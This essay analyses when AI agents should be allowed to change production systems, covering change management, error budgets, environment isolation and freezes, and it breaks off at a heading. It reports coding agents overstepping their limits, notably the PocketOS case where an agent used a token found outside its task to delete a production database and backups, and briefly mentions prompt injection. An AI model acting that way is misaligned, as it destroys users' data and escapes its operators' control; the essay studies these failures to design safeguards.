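# When AI agents should be allowed to change production systems

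## Production changes and how operations teams control them

Production is the live system that serves real users and holds their data, such as an online shop, a bank's app or a booking site. Engineers release new code to it, edit its settings, add servers and reorganise data, and any of these changes can break the service. Operations teams, who keep such systems running, have spent decades developing routines for making changes with little harm to users. AI agents now make some of the same changes, so what an agent should be allowed to do depends first on how those routines work.

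### A configuration edit on its way to production

Suppose an online shop runs on 40 web servers that share one database. Each server can open up to 20 database connections, and the database accepts at most 1,000 in total. Pages load slowly at busy hours, so an engineer decides to raise each server's limit to 50. This means changing one number in a configuration file, which lists the settings the software reads when it starts.

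The engineer first tries the change in development, a private copy of the service where a failure affects nobody else. The engineer then tries it in staging, a shared copy that resembles production but has no customers. The shop's staging copy has two servers with 50 connections each. The database can easily handle the total of 100, and every test passes.

The same edit on all 40 production servers would permit 2,000 connections, twice what the database accepts. Because surprises like this are common, careful teams start with a canary release, in which they change a small part of the system, compare it with the rest, and continue only if error rates and response times hold steady. With four canary servers, the highest possible total is 4 × 50 + 36 × 20 = 920 connections, so the canary looks healthy. At ten servers, the total reaches 1,100 and the database starts refusing connections. The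 engineer then does a rollback, returning the system to its state before the change. This is easy here because the engineer only has to set the number back to 20 and reload the servers.

The blast radius of a change is the number of users, services or records that it can harm if it fails. In this case, only ten of 40 servers had the new setting, but it could harm more than a quarter of the customers because all the servers share one database. Customers on unchanged servers can also have their connections refused. A canary limits the blast radius only to the extent that it is separate from the rest of the system.

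Configuration edits deserve as much attention as code changes. In the public incident reports reviewed for the essay *Reading postmortems*, configuration bugs were the most common cause of severe outages, ahead of bugs in code. The essay rests on an informal search, but its finding matches what other engineers describe. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, treats a configuration edit like any other change in its *Change Management* handbook page. The same rules apply in staging, because GitLab's releases depend on it.

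### Service level objectives and error budgets

Any team that makes changes will sometimes cause failures, so it has to decide how much failure is acceptable. A service level objective states that decision as a number, such as 99.99% availability over 30 days. Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, gives the standard argument against aiming for 100%. Users reach a service through a laptop, home WiFi, an internet provider and the power grid, which together fail far more than 0.001% of the time, so users can't tell a perfect service from one that is available 99.999% of the time.

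The error budget is one minus the availability target. Over 30 days, a 99.99% target allows about 4.3 minutes of complete outage, and a 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes. A team may use the budget however it likes, and mostly uses it for releases. When the budget runs out, the team stops risky changes until the service has recovered some of it. A ten-minute failure would use up the 99.99% budget more than twice over if it affected every user, but only about 2% of it if it affected a canary group of 1% of users.

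Google introduced the error budget to settle a conflict between developers, who wanted to release changes, and operations staff, who were called at night when systems failed and wanted nothing to change. Operations staff had added reviews and gates, and developers had responded by calling their launches "flag flips" or "incremental updates" so that the gates no longer applied. Any rule that depends on what a change is called can be evaded this way.

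### Standard, normal and emergency changes

The most widely used vocabulary for approving changes comes from ITIL, a framework for managing IT services that the company PeopleCert publishes. ITIL defines a change broadly, as adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service, according to *Change Enablement in the Cloud* (2024), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, from the trade site ITSM.tools, describes the three kinds of change as follows.

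A standard change is low-risk, repeatable and approved in advance. Replacing a crashed web server with an identical one would usually qualify. AWS's *Change and release management* gives more exact criteria: a defined trigger, documented and proven steps, prior authorisation and, usually, low risk.

A normal change needs its own assessment and approval, and the depth of the assessment depends on the risk. The connection edit is a normal change, at least the first time it is made.

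An emergency change is one that can't wait, typically because the service is down or a security hole is open. Approval is quicker, and a review follows.

Under older practice, teams sent many changes to a change advisory board, a committee that met to discuss them. ITIL 4 replaced this with a "change authority", which can be a colleague, a team, a business manager or an automated check in the release software, so having software approve changes is not new. PeopleCert has since released ITIL Version 5, but according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the guides to individual practices were unchanged at first, with revisions planned for the second half of 2026.

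Companies usually divide the middle category further. GitLab, for example, has four levels of criticality. A change that will take production down is always at the top level. If it can be planned, it needs at least two weeks' notice, a senior engineer or manager from a different team has to approve it, and the engineer on call stays with it from start to finish. Changes at the lowest level need no approval, and GitLab records them mainly so that others can see them. An edit to the database's own configuration is at least at the second-highest level. The shop's edit breaks the database but changes only the web servers' settings, so an engineer in a hurry could easily file it at a lower level.

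### The share of outages that follow changes

Operations teams control changes because changes start so many outages. In its 2016 book, Google put the share at roughly 70% but didn't describe the data behind the figure. Google's later *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of postmortems, the reports engineers write after an incident, from 2010 to 2017. Releases of new code triggered 37% of the outages and releases of new configuration 31%, for a total of 68%. Changes in user behaviour triggered 9%, and hardware 2%.

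This appears to be the most recent breakdown Google has made public. Google lists only the top eight triggers, yet their shares add up to exactly 100%, so the percentages may cover only outages with those triggers, not all outages. The years overlap with those of the 2016 estimate, so the agreement between 70% and 68% is weaker confirmation than it looks. The data also end before language models had any part in operations.

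*Incidents*, an engineer's analysis, ranks triggers by cumulative harm to customers instead of by number of incidents. Changes were still the most common trigger, but they accounted for only about a third of the harm. Overall, changes are the largest single source of outages, with a share of roughly a third to 70% depending on the company and the measure.

These figures don't measure the probability that a given change fails. If 70 of 100 outages follow changes, the chance of failure per change is 7% for a team that made 1,000 changes and 0.007% for a team that made a million. Google's tables don't include the number of changes. The numbers on AI agents are hard to use for the same reason.

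### What an AI agent adds to older automation

An AI agent here means a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's control interface. It produces a call to one of them, ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model uses the result to produce the next call. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems in network and IT operations, describes a typical case. A service slows down after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes, queries logs and measurements, and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature. Any change to the system must then pass policy checks and go through a canary release with automatic rollback.

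Automation has a good record in this field. Google argued in 2016 that automating gradual rollouts, fault detection and rollback made releases faster and safer, because people get tired and stop paying attention to repetitive work. But in that kind of automation, engineers decide in advance what will happen and when, whereas an agent chooses its own action, quite possibly one that nobody has reviewed for that situation.

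Some existing change rules fit AI agents poorly. AWS suggests, as a rule of thumb, that resources deployed automatically, without a person triggering them, need no change ticket. This is sensible for its intended case, a group of servers that grows under conditions someone set beforehand, but read literally it would exempt almost everything an agent does. Approval for a standard change covers a documented procedure, so an agent can reasonably use it to run one tested operation, such as restarting a particular service. That approval doesn't extend to an instruction like "fix the slow pages", which has no documented steps to approve.

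Agents also act quickly and at scale, so their failures can reach further and spread faster than those a human operator causes. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and two colleagues at Google, makes this point in describing the company's use of agents in operations. The paper adds that engineering organisations hope to use AI to quadruple the number of code changes they produce, which would also quadruple failures if each change stayed as risky as before.

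Finally, someone who can write to a log, support ticket or web page that an agent reads can plant instructions there, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A restart script runs the same steps whatever the log contains.

Bilal and colleagues conclude from literature up to August 2026 that the evidence for safety has not kept pace with the authority that agents receive. The evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much thinner for agents that change configurations or run without supervision.

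### Expected harm

A simple formula ties these conditions together:

expected harm = chance that the change fails × harm per minute × minutes until someone undoes it

It resembles another principle Google uses, that reliability depends on how often a system fails and how long repair takes. It also includes harm per minute, because the same failure does more harm in some places and at some hours than in others.

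Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests a minute at peak and 1,000 at three in the morning, and a change has a 1% chance of making every request fail. At peak, with an engineer watching who can undo it in ten minutes, the expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000 × 10 = 1,000 failed requests. A canary on a tenth of the traffic reduces that to 100, if it really is separate from the rest of the system. At three in the morning, with everyone asleep and two hours until somebody reacts, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 × 120 = 1,200 failed requests, slightly more than at peak without a canary.

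| Condition | Factor that it moves |
|---|---|
| Environment | Harm per minute: close to nothing in development, the full amount in production |
| Time of day and week | Minutes until someone undoes the change, which depend on who is at work; also harm per minute, which follows traffic |
| Load and spare capacity | Chance of failure, since a system near its limit tolerates less; also harm per minute |
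| Kind of action | Minutes until someone undoes it: seconds for a setting, perhaps hours for a database migration |
| Canary release | Harm per minute, because fewer users meet the fault |

The factors partly depend on each other. A failure that hits every user sets off alarms at once, while one that hits 1% may go unnoticed for an hour, so a small canary needs closer monitoring than a full release. Before acting, an agent or the software around it has to determine which row of the table applies. In the system that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, a risk check before each proposed action covers ongoing deployments, active incidents, the state of the error budget and the time of day.

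Agents may also reduce the last factor. Papapanagiotou and colleagues found in a controlled comparison that showing on-call engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident cut the mean time to stop the harm by 10%. The model only advised and people made the changes, so the result supports using agents to diagnose faults but doesn't show how much time an agent saves or loses when it applies the fix itself.

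The last factor, the number of minutes until a change is undone, does not fit lost data. If a change deletes customer records and no backup exists, nobody can undo it, and most of the harm happens at the moment of deletion instead of building up by the minute. Lost data is better treated as a fixed loss added to the formula's result, because a faster rollback does not reduce it.

### Counts of agent damage

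Using the formula for agents would require knowing how often their changes fail, but no reliable rate exists. There are only collections of incidents, and the largest on this subject comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products, including one for AI agents. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), Cyera's researchers Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a language model, and checked the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm with no outside attacker involved.

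Halamish and Tokarev's count of 188 incidents is not very reliable. Their three categories hold 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, and they don't explain the difference. They describe the 188 as involving corporate production environments, but their examples include an agent that wiped much of a user's own Windows drive and robotaxis that stopped in traffic. The most relevant cases here are the 65 of deleted data or code and the 30 of disrupted services, but even those are mixed in relevance.

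A larger problem is that nobody has published the total number of agent actions, so the failure rate is unknown. Sixty-five deletions would be alarming among 10,000 actions and remarkably few among a billion. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but when use is rising, the count can rise whether the failure rate is climbing, flat or falling. They also believe that companies conceal many incidents, which would make the true count higher by an unknown amount.

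Public databases have the same limits. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that labels AI incidents from news reports. One entry from July 2026, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, has an AI-generated summary and is mostly about attackers using agents against other people's systems, not agents breaking systems they were supposed to maintain. Cyera drew partly on OECD data, so neither source can serve as independent confirmation of the other.

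Companies that run agents at scale could calculate how often the runs go wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google's incident-response agent has run across thousands of incidents and that Google records every run, but they don't give the share that went wrong. Until someone publishes such a figure, along with the rate for people doing the same work, a team has to guess the first factor in the formula for its own agents. It can measure the other two, which are how many users a change reaches and how long a rollback takes.

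## Development, staging and production environments

The number of users a change reaches depends first on the environment where the agent makes it. Engineers call development, staging and production "environment tiers" because a change passes through them in that order on its way to customers.

In the shop example, each tier contained what its name suggests. But a team can call anything "staging", including a server that customers use, so the name is a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do.

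### Four tests for production

For the purpose of an agent's authority, an environment is production if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Does it serve real users?
2. Does it hold real data?
3. Does it share resources with production?
4. Does it hold credentials that reach production?

Real users include colleagues, customers trying out a beta version, and a partner company whose software still calls a "test" address it was given two years ago.

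Teams like to fill staging with a copy of the production database because it reproduces faults that invented data would miss. Deleting the copy does little harm, since the original still exists. But an agent that reads it can put customers' names into a log or a request to an outside service, and a rollback can't undo that. Removing personal details from the copy avoids this problem.

Shared resources are easier to overlook. In the earlier example, the shop's production servers could open 800 of the 1,000 connections that its database accepts. Suppose the shop's two staging servers used the same database. An agent that raised the staging limit from 50 connections per server to 150 would bring the possible total to 1,100, and customers could be refused at peak even though the agent changed only staging. Similarly, a shared email service may send test messages to real customers.

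Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a program presents to prove it has permission. Any program that can read a key can use it, so a developer's laptop with a production key in some forgotten file counts as production for an agent that runs there. Many laptops would therefore fall under production rules, but I don't think this would make coding agents useless, because a laptop stops counting as production once its owner moves the key to a place the agent can't read.

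The tests don't measure how much a service matters. A live checkout and a live internal report that five managers read on Mondays are both production, but they differ in criticality, which mostly determines the harm per minute when they fail. Companies reasonably set stricter rules for more critical services, as Amazon does for its most critical retail systems. An unimportant service should still be treated as production, since it may hold the only copy of its data.

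### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting provider. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted that database. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

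The founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X before he knew whether anyone could recover the data. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk space where a database keeps its files. It did this with a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task.

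PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the hosting service. The agent sent a single volumeDelete request with the volume's identifier. The API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold both production data and the backups. Crane pointed to a line in Railway's documentation that says "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could restore was three months old.

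The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and the press gave much attention to the "confession" it produced. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume's identifier was shared between environments. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked about an earlier action composes a plausible explanation and may have no access to the actual cause. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands, but that rule is about git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and covers a database volume only by analogy. There is firmer evidence that the deletion happened despite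 written instructions.

Railway replied four days after the deletion with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called volumeDelete on a production volume, and that the API carried out the request at once. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

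The two accounts differ on how far Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab listed narrower types, including a token tied to one project and, if the user wishes, to one environment. He conceded that the token at issue had the widest access possible and that the process of creating it had steered users toward such access. Both can be partly right, because the types Abdelwahab listed mostly limit where a token works, not which operations it permits. A token for changing production domains might therefore have been able to delete production volumes even in its narrower form, but a token limited to staging could not have.

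They also differ on the backups. Railway keeps its own "disaster backups" at another site, even if the customer configures none. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. That would not reassure a customer much if they didn't know the other copies existed. Crane reported that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

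Cursor and Anthropic seem not to have commented publicly. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and ABC News had asked both for comment for *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Cursor's position is known only from its documentation. Crane quotes it as promising guardrails that can stop tool calls that might destroy production environments.

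Reports conflict on how much data came back. On 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with "all their data". Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete. The trade site Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months. Its article follows Crane's first post closely and doesn't mention the later recovery, so it is probably out of date. Railway most likely did recover the deleted database, but only the two companies involved have confirmed this. PocketOS had been working from the three-month-old copy for about three days, so someone must have had to merge the bookings made in that time with the recovered data.

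The danger of volumeDelete was known before the PocketOS accident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April and losing production data. A Railway employee answered that the operation was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the accident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as website deletions.

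### A production database in the place of a test one

A second accident followed on 28 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which quotes the opening of the developer's Reddit post. He wrote that he had heard a lot about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and decided to try it. Within ten minutes it had wiped his entire database. He added that weaker models had worked on the same project and had never done this.

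The fullest retelling of the post is a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). Its title quotes the agent's message to the developer, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." While reworking some pages of a personal website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to his live database at Supabase, a hosting service. He allowed it to run commands and repair the content and the schema (the structure of the tables).

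The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages schema changes. Prisma keeps a folder of migrations, small files that each describe one change to a database's structure. To work out the structure all the migrations produce together, Prisma can empty a scratch database, called the shadow database, and replay every migration in it. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a schema and supplied the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

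All 22 tables were reset. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated migrations folder didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Everything known about this case comes from one anonymous post, so the details may be unreliable. But the mechanism is plausible, and the makers of Prisma evidently consider this kind of accident a real problem. Two days after the incident, Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma 8 would have neither a reset command nor a shadow database.

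### Whether agents may act freely outside production

Many teams work on the principle that an agent needs supervision in production and can do what it likes elsewhere. The principle rests on three premises:

1. Staging is isolated, so nothing the agent does there reaches production.
2. Losing a staging environment is cheap.
3. The agent knows which environment it is in.

Isolation failed at PocketOS because the agent, working on a staging task, could use a token that worked everywhere. It could therefore reach production at any time, though no one had decided that it should. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That distinction matters for deciding who was at fault, but it doesn't change what the agent was able to do.

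Teams can usually assume that an agent's mistakes in staging will do little harm. Neither accident contradicts this, because in both cases the agent destroyed production data. But a company's releases may depend on staging, as GitLab's do. If 30 engineers share a staging environment and an agent breaks it for four hours, the company can lose up to 120 hours of work. It can also lose the only copy of test data that somebody spent weeks preparing. Teams can make the assumption true by building staging from scripts, so that they can recreate it in minutes.

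The weakest premise seems to be that the agent knows which environment it is in. In July, the agent passed a live database to a tool that expected a disposable one. At PocketOS, the agent mistook a production volume for a staging one, if its explanation is roughly right. Abdelwahab argues that this is typical because agents, unlike people, often don't know that production and staging mean different things when an API treats them alike. He overestimates people, since a customer of his own company had deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier. Part of the trouble is that a volume identifier is a string of letters and digits, and a database address often doesn't show which environment it belongs to, so anyone working from these alone has to guess.

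Newer models may well misidentify the environment less often, but a low error rate isn't enough to satisfy the principle. An agent that can reach production has to identify the environment correctly before every destructive action, and a single error may be enough to lose the data. The July agent ran on a newer model than the one at PocketOS, which Crane had chosen because it was the best on offer, but two accidents can't show whether the error rate is rising or falling.

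If staging is isolated from production, an agent that mistakes one environment for the other can't harm production, because its requests will fail. Without that isolation, production's safety depends entirely on the agent's judgement. The principle therefore holds only in a narrower form, that an agent may act freely in an environment if the answer to all four tests is no and the owner accepts that the environment may be lost. The July case didn't meet this condition, because the developer had connected the agent to the live database himself.

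### What makes a boundary between tiers real

A boundary between environments is effective if it holds even when the agent is wrong about which environment it is in. Four kinds of separation help with this, and the PocketOS case shows what happens without them.

| What to separate | What separation means | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Staging and production sit in different accounts at the hosting provider | One token reached everything in the account |
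| Credentials | Nothing the agent can read contains a key that works in production | A file outside the task contained such a token |
| Networks | The agent's machine can't connect to production or to the interface that controls it | An ordinary web request reached Railway's API |
| Backups | Deleting the original can't delete the copies | The customer's backups were on the same volume; Railway's own copies survived |

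Credentials should come before separate accounts, which don't help much if a staging file contains a key to the production account. Separate accounts do make credential mistakes less likely, because a key created in the staging account can't work in the production account.

Teams commonly enforce network separation by placing the production database behind a firewall that accepts connections only from the production servers. This would have stopped the agent in July, but not the one at PocketOS, which never connected to the database and instead told the hosting provider to delete the disk that stored it. An agent's network rules therefore have to cover the provider's control interface as well as the databases.

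Separate backups don't prevent an accident, but they can determine whether a company loses its records. The PocketOS customers got their data back because there were copies at another site. A developer named Alexey Grigorev had a similar accident in March 2026. According to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Claude Code ran destructive commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and deleted both the production systems and their backups. The OECD summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence, but it describes the same pattern, in which whoever could delete the data could also delete the copies.

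Hosting companies can build in some of this separation so that customers don't have to remember to do it. The coding platform Replit did this with its databases after its agent reportedly deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*).

Some agents need to work in both staging and production, so the two can't be completely separated for them. These agents need reliable tier labels, which should come from an inventory that lists the identifier, tier and owner of every server, database and volume. The software that creates a resource can add it to the inventory at the same time. When an agent proposes an action, a policy check in ordinary software outside the model looks up the resource's identifier and applies the rules for its tier, whatever environment the agent believes it is in. A resource missing from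 the inventory should count as production.

In the PocketOS case, the check would have found the volume's identifier listed as production and held the request, but only if the request had passed through the check. The agent sent it straight to Railway. A check based only on the command's name would have let the July command through as a comparison of two schemas. To stop it, the check would have had to look up every database address in the command, including the one supplied as the shadow database.

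Labels also go out of date. Suppose a team labels a demonstration site as staging and shows it to a customer, who starts entering orders. The inventory still lists the site as staging, so the check will approve actions it should stop. An out-of-date label can be worse than a missing one, which would have led to a refusal. Teams can catch some of these cases by looking for contradictions, such as a "staging" database that receives traffic from the public internet.

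### What official rules require

Rules on separating environments predate AI agents. The main American reference is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. Federal agencies have to follow it, and many companies do voluntarily. One of its controls is to test changes in a separate environment before making them in the operational one. The separation may be physical or logical (enforced by software on shared machines), but activity in the test environment must not affect the operational one. NIST's baselines require this control only for high-impact systems, those whose failure could cause severe harm.

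A further control requires organisations to approve and document the use of live data in preproduction environments, and to protect those environments at the same level as the data. This is close to the test about real data, but the control isn't in any standard baseline, so organisations have to choose to add it.

The European Union goes further for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and a 2024 Commission regulation sets out the detailed requirements. Financial firms must separate all components of their production environments, including accounts, data and connections, from development and testing. Environments outside production may hold production data only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form, though firms can make exceptions for specific tests, for a limited time and with approval. Firms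 may test in production only if they identify and justify each occasion, limit its length and have it approved.

DORA also requires financial firms that restore backups on their own systems to use systems that are physically and logically segregated from the source system. This rule addresses the weakness that caused the most damage at PocketOS, but it didn't apply there because PocketOS serves car rental companies.

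Neither text was written with AI agents in mind, and both leave a gap. A firm could satisfy an auditor with separate accounts and networks even if a developer had left a production token in a file on a laptop. With human developers the risk was tolerable, since few of them would search the disk for a stray token and use it on a task it wasn't meant for. The agent at PocketOS did so during routine work. Firms that use agents therefore need to check repeatedly for production credentials in the places an agent can read, because people keep creating new ones.

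## Maintenance windows, deployment hours and change freezes

Some changes to production are safe at one hour and dangerous at another. Companies use three kinds of rule to control the timing:

- A maintenance window is an agreed period in which users accept disruption. It is usually at night or on a weekend, when few of them are around.
- Deployment hours are the hours in which a team releases changes because engineers are at work to watch them. They are usually in the daytime on weekdays.
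- A change freeze is a period in which a company forbids changes except by special permission. It may last a weekend or several weeks.

Maintenance windows are often at night, when fewer people are using the system, while deployment hours are often during the workday, when engineers are available to fix problems. Telling an agent to "make changes only at safe times" is therefore ambiguous.

### Night or day

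Suppose a change to the online shop has a 2% chance of making every request fail. At night the shop receives 1,000 requests a minute, and the engineer on call needs 40 minutes to wake up, log in and find the fault, so the expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 × 40 = 800 failed requests. On an ordinary weekday the shop receives 4,000 requests a minute, but engineers at their desks undo the change in 10 minutes, so the expected harm is also 0.02 × 4,000 × 10 = 800 failed requests.

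Day and night are equally good times for the change because traffic is four times higher by day but repair is four times faster. Night would be better if traffic varied more than repair time, and day would be better if it varied less.

The formula probably makes night changes look slightly better than they are, because it treats every minute of an outage as equally bad. Slack, the workplace messaging company, heard from customers that a short interruption was a "blip" but became more disruptive after about ten minutes. By that standard, a 40-minute outage at night is worse than a 10-minute outage by day, even if the same number of requests fail. Nights may also be busier than a team thinks. A post on AWS's community site describes a start-up whose engineers stayed late to release changes when they expected few users to be online. They later learned that some customers depended on the service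 outside business hours.

The choice between night and day is much clearer for work that is certain to interrupt the service. If an upgrade requires the shop to close for 15 minutes, a faster response from engineers won't shorten the closure. The shop would lose 15,000 requests at night and 60,000 by day. Maintenance windows are meant for this kind of work, and deployment hours are for changes that should not disrupt anyone but might. If an upgrade is both certain to interrupt the service and likely to go wrong, the team needs a night window with engineers on shift.

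### If an agent can undo the failure

An agent doesn't sleep, which could break the tie between night and day. If an agent detected a failed change and undid it in five minutes at any hour, the expected harm would be 100 failed requests at night and 400 by day. The agent should then make its changes at night, when there is less traffic.

This depends on the agent undoing the change reliably. Suppose it undoes four failures out of five in five minutes, but misreads the fifth and makes it worse, causing a three-hour outage. The average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 180 = 40 minutes, the same as the engineer on call needed, so an agent that is right 80% of the time could be no better than waking someone up.

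The errors may also be correlated, because an agent that misunderstood the system when it chose a change can misunderstand it again when it checks the result. Ordinary alarms with fixed thresholds, connected to a tested rollback script, don't share this weakness, so they should detect and undo bad changes where possible.

A reasonable rule is to restrict each type of change an agent makes to deployment hours until automatic rollback has worked for that type with engineers watching. After that, the agent can make the same type of change at night if somebody is on call for failures that the rollback misses.

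### Amazon's and GitLab's release rules

Amazon leaves the choice of hours to each team. *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, by Amazon engineer Clare Liguori, describes the company's release software (announced in AWS, *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article*, 2020). Changes reach production through a pipeline, which automatically tests them and releases them in stages. According to a summary by Graphite, which sells code review tools, a pipeline can hold a release during an incident or at certain times, such as outside core business hours. Some teams prefer to release when plenty of people are available to respond. Lumigo (2020), which sells monitoring software, lists the same controls in its summary of another Amazon article and adds that bad measurements from the system can hold a release.

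Feature flags, which switch parts of a program on and off, and configuration edits go through separate pipelines from code. Much of agents' operations work is editing settings, so a rule that restricts only when code can be deployed would not cover it.

GitLab generally advises engineers to schedule changes early in their working day, so that several hours remain for unexpected effects to appear. When a change includes a risky step, such as a planned switch to a backup system, they consider a low-traffic period. They also check whether another risky change or a change of shift falls at the same time. If a change requires downtime, GitLab aims to announce it five to six weeks ahead and reminds customers four times in the final two weeks.

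GitLab calls its change freezes Production Change Locks, which can be soft or hard. A soft lock blocks the two highest levels of infrastructure change but allows low-risk changes and most releases of new code. The engineer on call must agree to any release that goes beyond the canary. A hard lock blocks all of these, including changes so minor that they normally need no approval. Changes needed to resolve a serious incident are still allowed with approval.

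GitLab has a soft lock every weekend, from 01:00 UTC on Saturday to 21:00 UTC on Sunday. Its hard locks cover 100 hours around Thanksgiving and just over 15 days at the end of the year. It reserves hard locks for times when few staff are available or its platform is unstable, and recommends a soft lock to teams that are only worried about stability during an event.

The hard lock works better for agents because it overrides standing permissions. A team may have approved an agent in advance to restart a certain service, but the team was assuming normal staffing. That approval should not apply during a hard freeze unless the freeze explicitly allows restarts.

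### The argument for freezes

The case for a change freeze has four premises:

1. Changes cause a large share of outages.
2. During some periods, an outage does more harm or takes longer to repair.
3. The changes can wait until the period is over.
4. Waiting does not cause more harm afterwards than it prevents.

The outage figures from Google and others support the first. A freeze can't prevent outages with other causes, such as hardware faults and surges in traffic.

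Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, freezes code changes for two main reasons, according to *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025). Some freezes protect users and the company's reputation during special events, and others spare engineers from repairs on weekends and holidays. Both reasons apply on Black Friday.

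A new feature can usually wait, but a repair for a known fault may be more urgent. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, notes that releasing software lowers risk by fixing flaws and raises it by introducing new ones. A freeze also doesn't prevent problems that occur on a set date. If a site's security certificate expires during a two-week freeze, visitors will get warnings or errors even though nobody has changed anything. Somebody has to look for such dates before the freeze starts.

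### The objection that changes pile up

The fourth premise is the most controversial, because developers don't stop writing code during a freeze. Suppose a team makes ten changes a day and each has a 2% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If the team holds its changes for ten days and then releases all hundred at once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

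These numbers make freezes look worse than they are. A team that released ten changes a day for ten days would also have an 87% chance of at least one failure over the whole period. The expected number of failures is two either way, as long as the changes don't interact.

The main disadvantage of a single large release is that its failures are harder to repair. Engineers looking for one bad change can halve the number of possible causes with each test, so they need up to four tests for ten changes and up to seven for a hundred. But a hundred changes have a 60% chance of containing two or more bad ones, compared with less than 2% for ten, so engineers may remove one bad change and find the service still broken. Rolling everything back is quicker, but it removes about 98 changes that worked.

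Interactions between changes make this worse. When a team releases changes every day, developers build each new change on a system that already includes the earlier ones, so they often notice conflicts in testing. After a freeze, the team releases changes all at once that have never run together in production.

Even so, a freeze can be worth it. Suppose a failure does five times as much harm per minute during a sales event as afterwards, and engineers take twice as long to repair failures after the freeze. The freeze still reduces the expected harm by 60%. In general, a freeze reduces expected harm if it lowers the harm per minute by a larger factor than it increases the repair time.

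Teams can also release the backlog gradually instead of all at once. If ten new changes arrive each day, a team that releases twenty a day clears a backlog of a hundred in ten days, with a 33% chance each day of at least one failure. Gradual release matters more for teams that use agents to write code. If agents quadruple the number of changes, as some engineering organisations hope, a ten-day freeze leaves a backlog of 400 changes, of which about eight can be expected to fail.

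Charity Majors, an engineer who writes the blog charity.wtf (2019), objects that freezes treat a symptom. She accepts that a team has good reason to avoid Friday releases if a release takes hours and a failure can halt work for days, but she thinks the team should urgently fix those problems rather than keep the ban forever. In another post on the blog, she concedes that freezes before weekends and big events are probably sensible for teams that can't find faults before their customers do. She thinks most teams lack the monitoring tools to do so. Most teams that give agents access to production presumably lack them too, so her argument supports freezes for now.

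### Meta's Diff Risk Score

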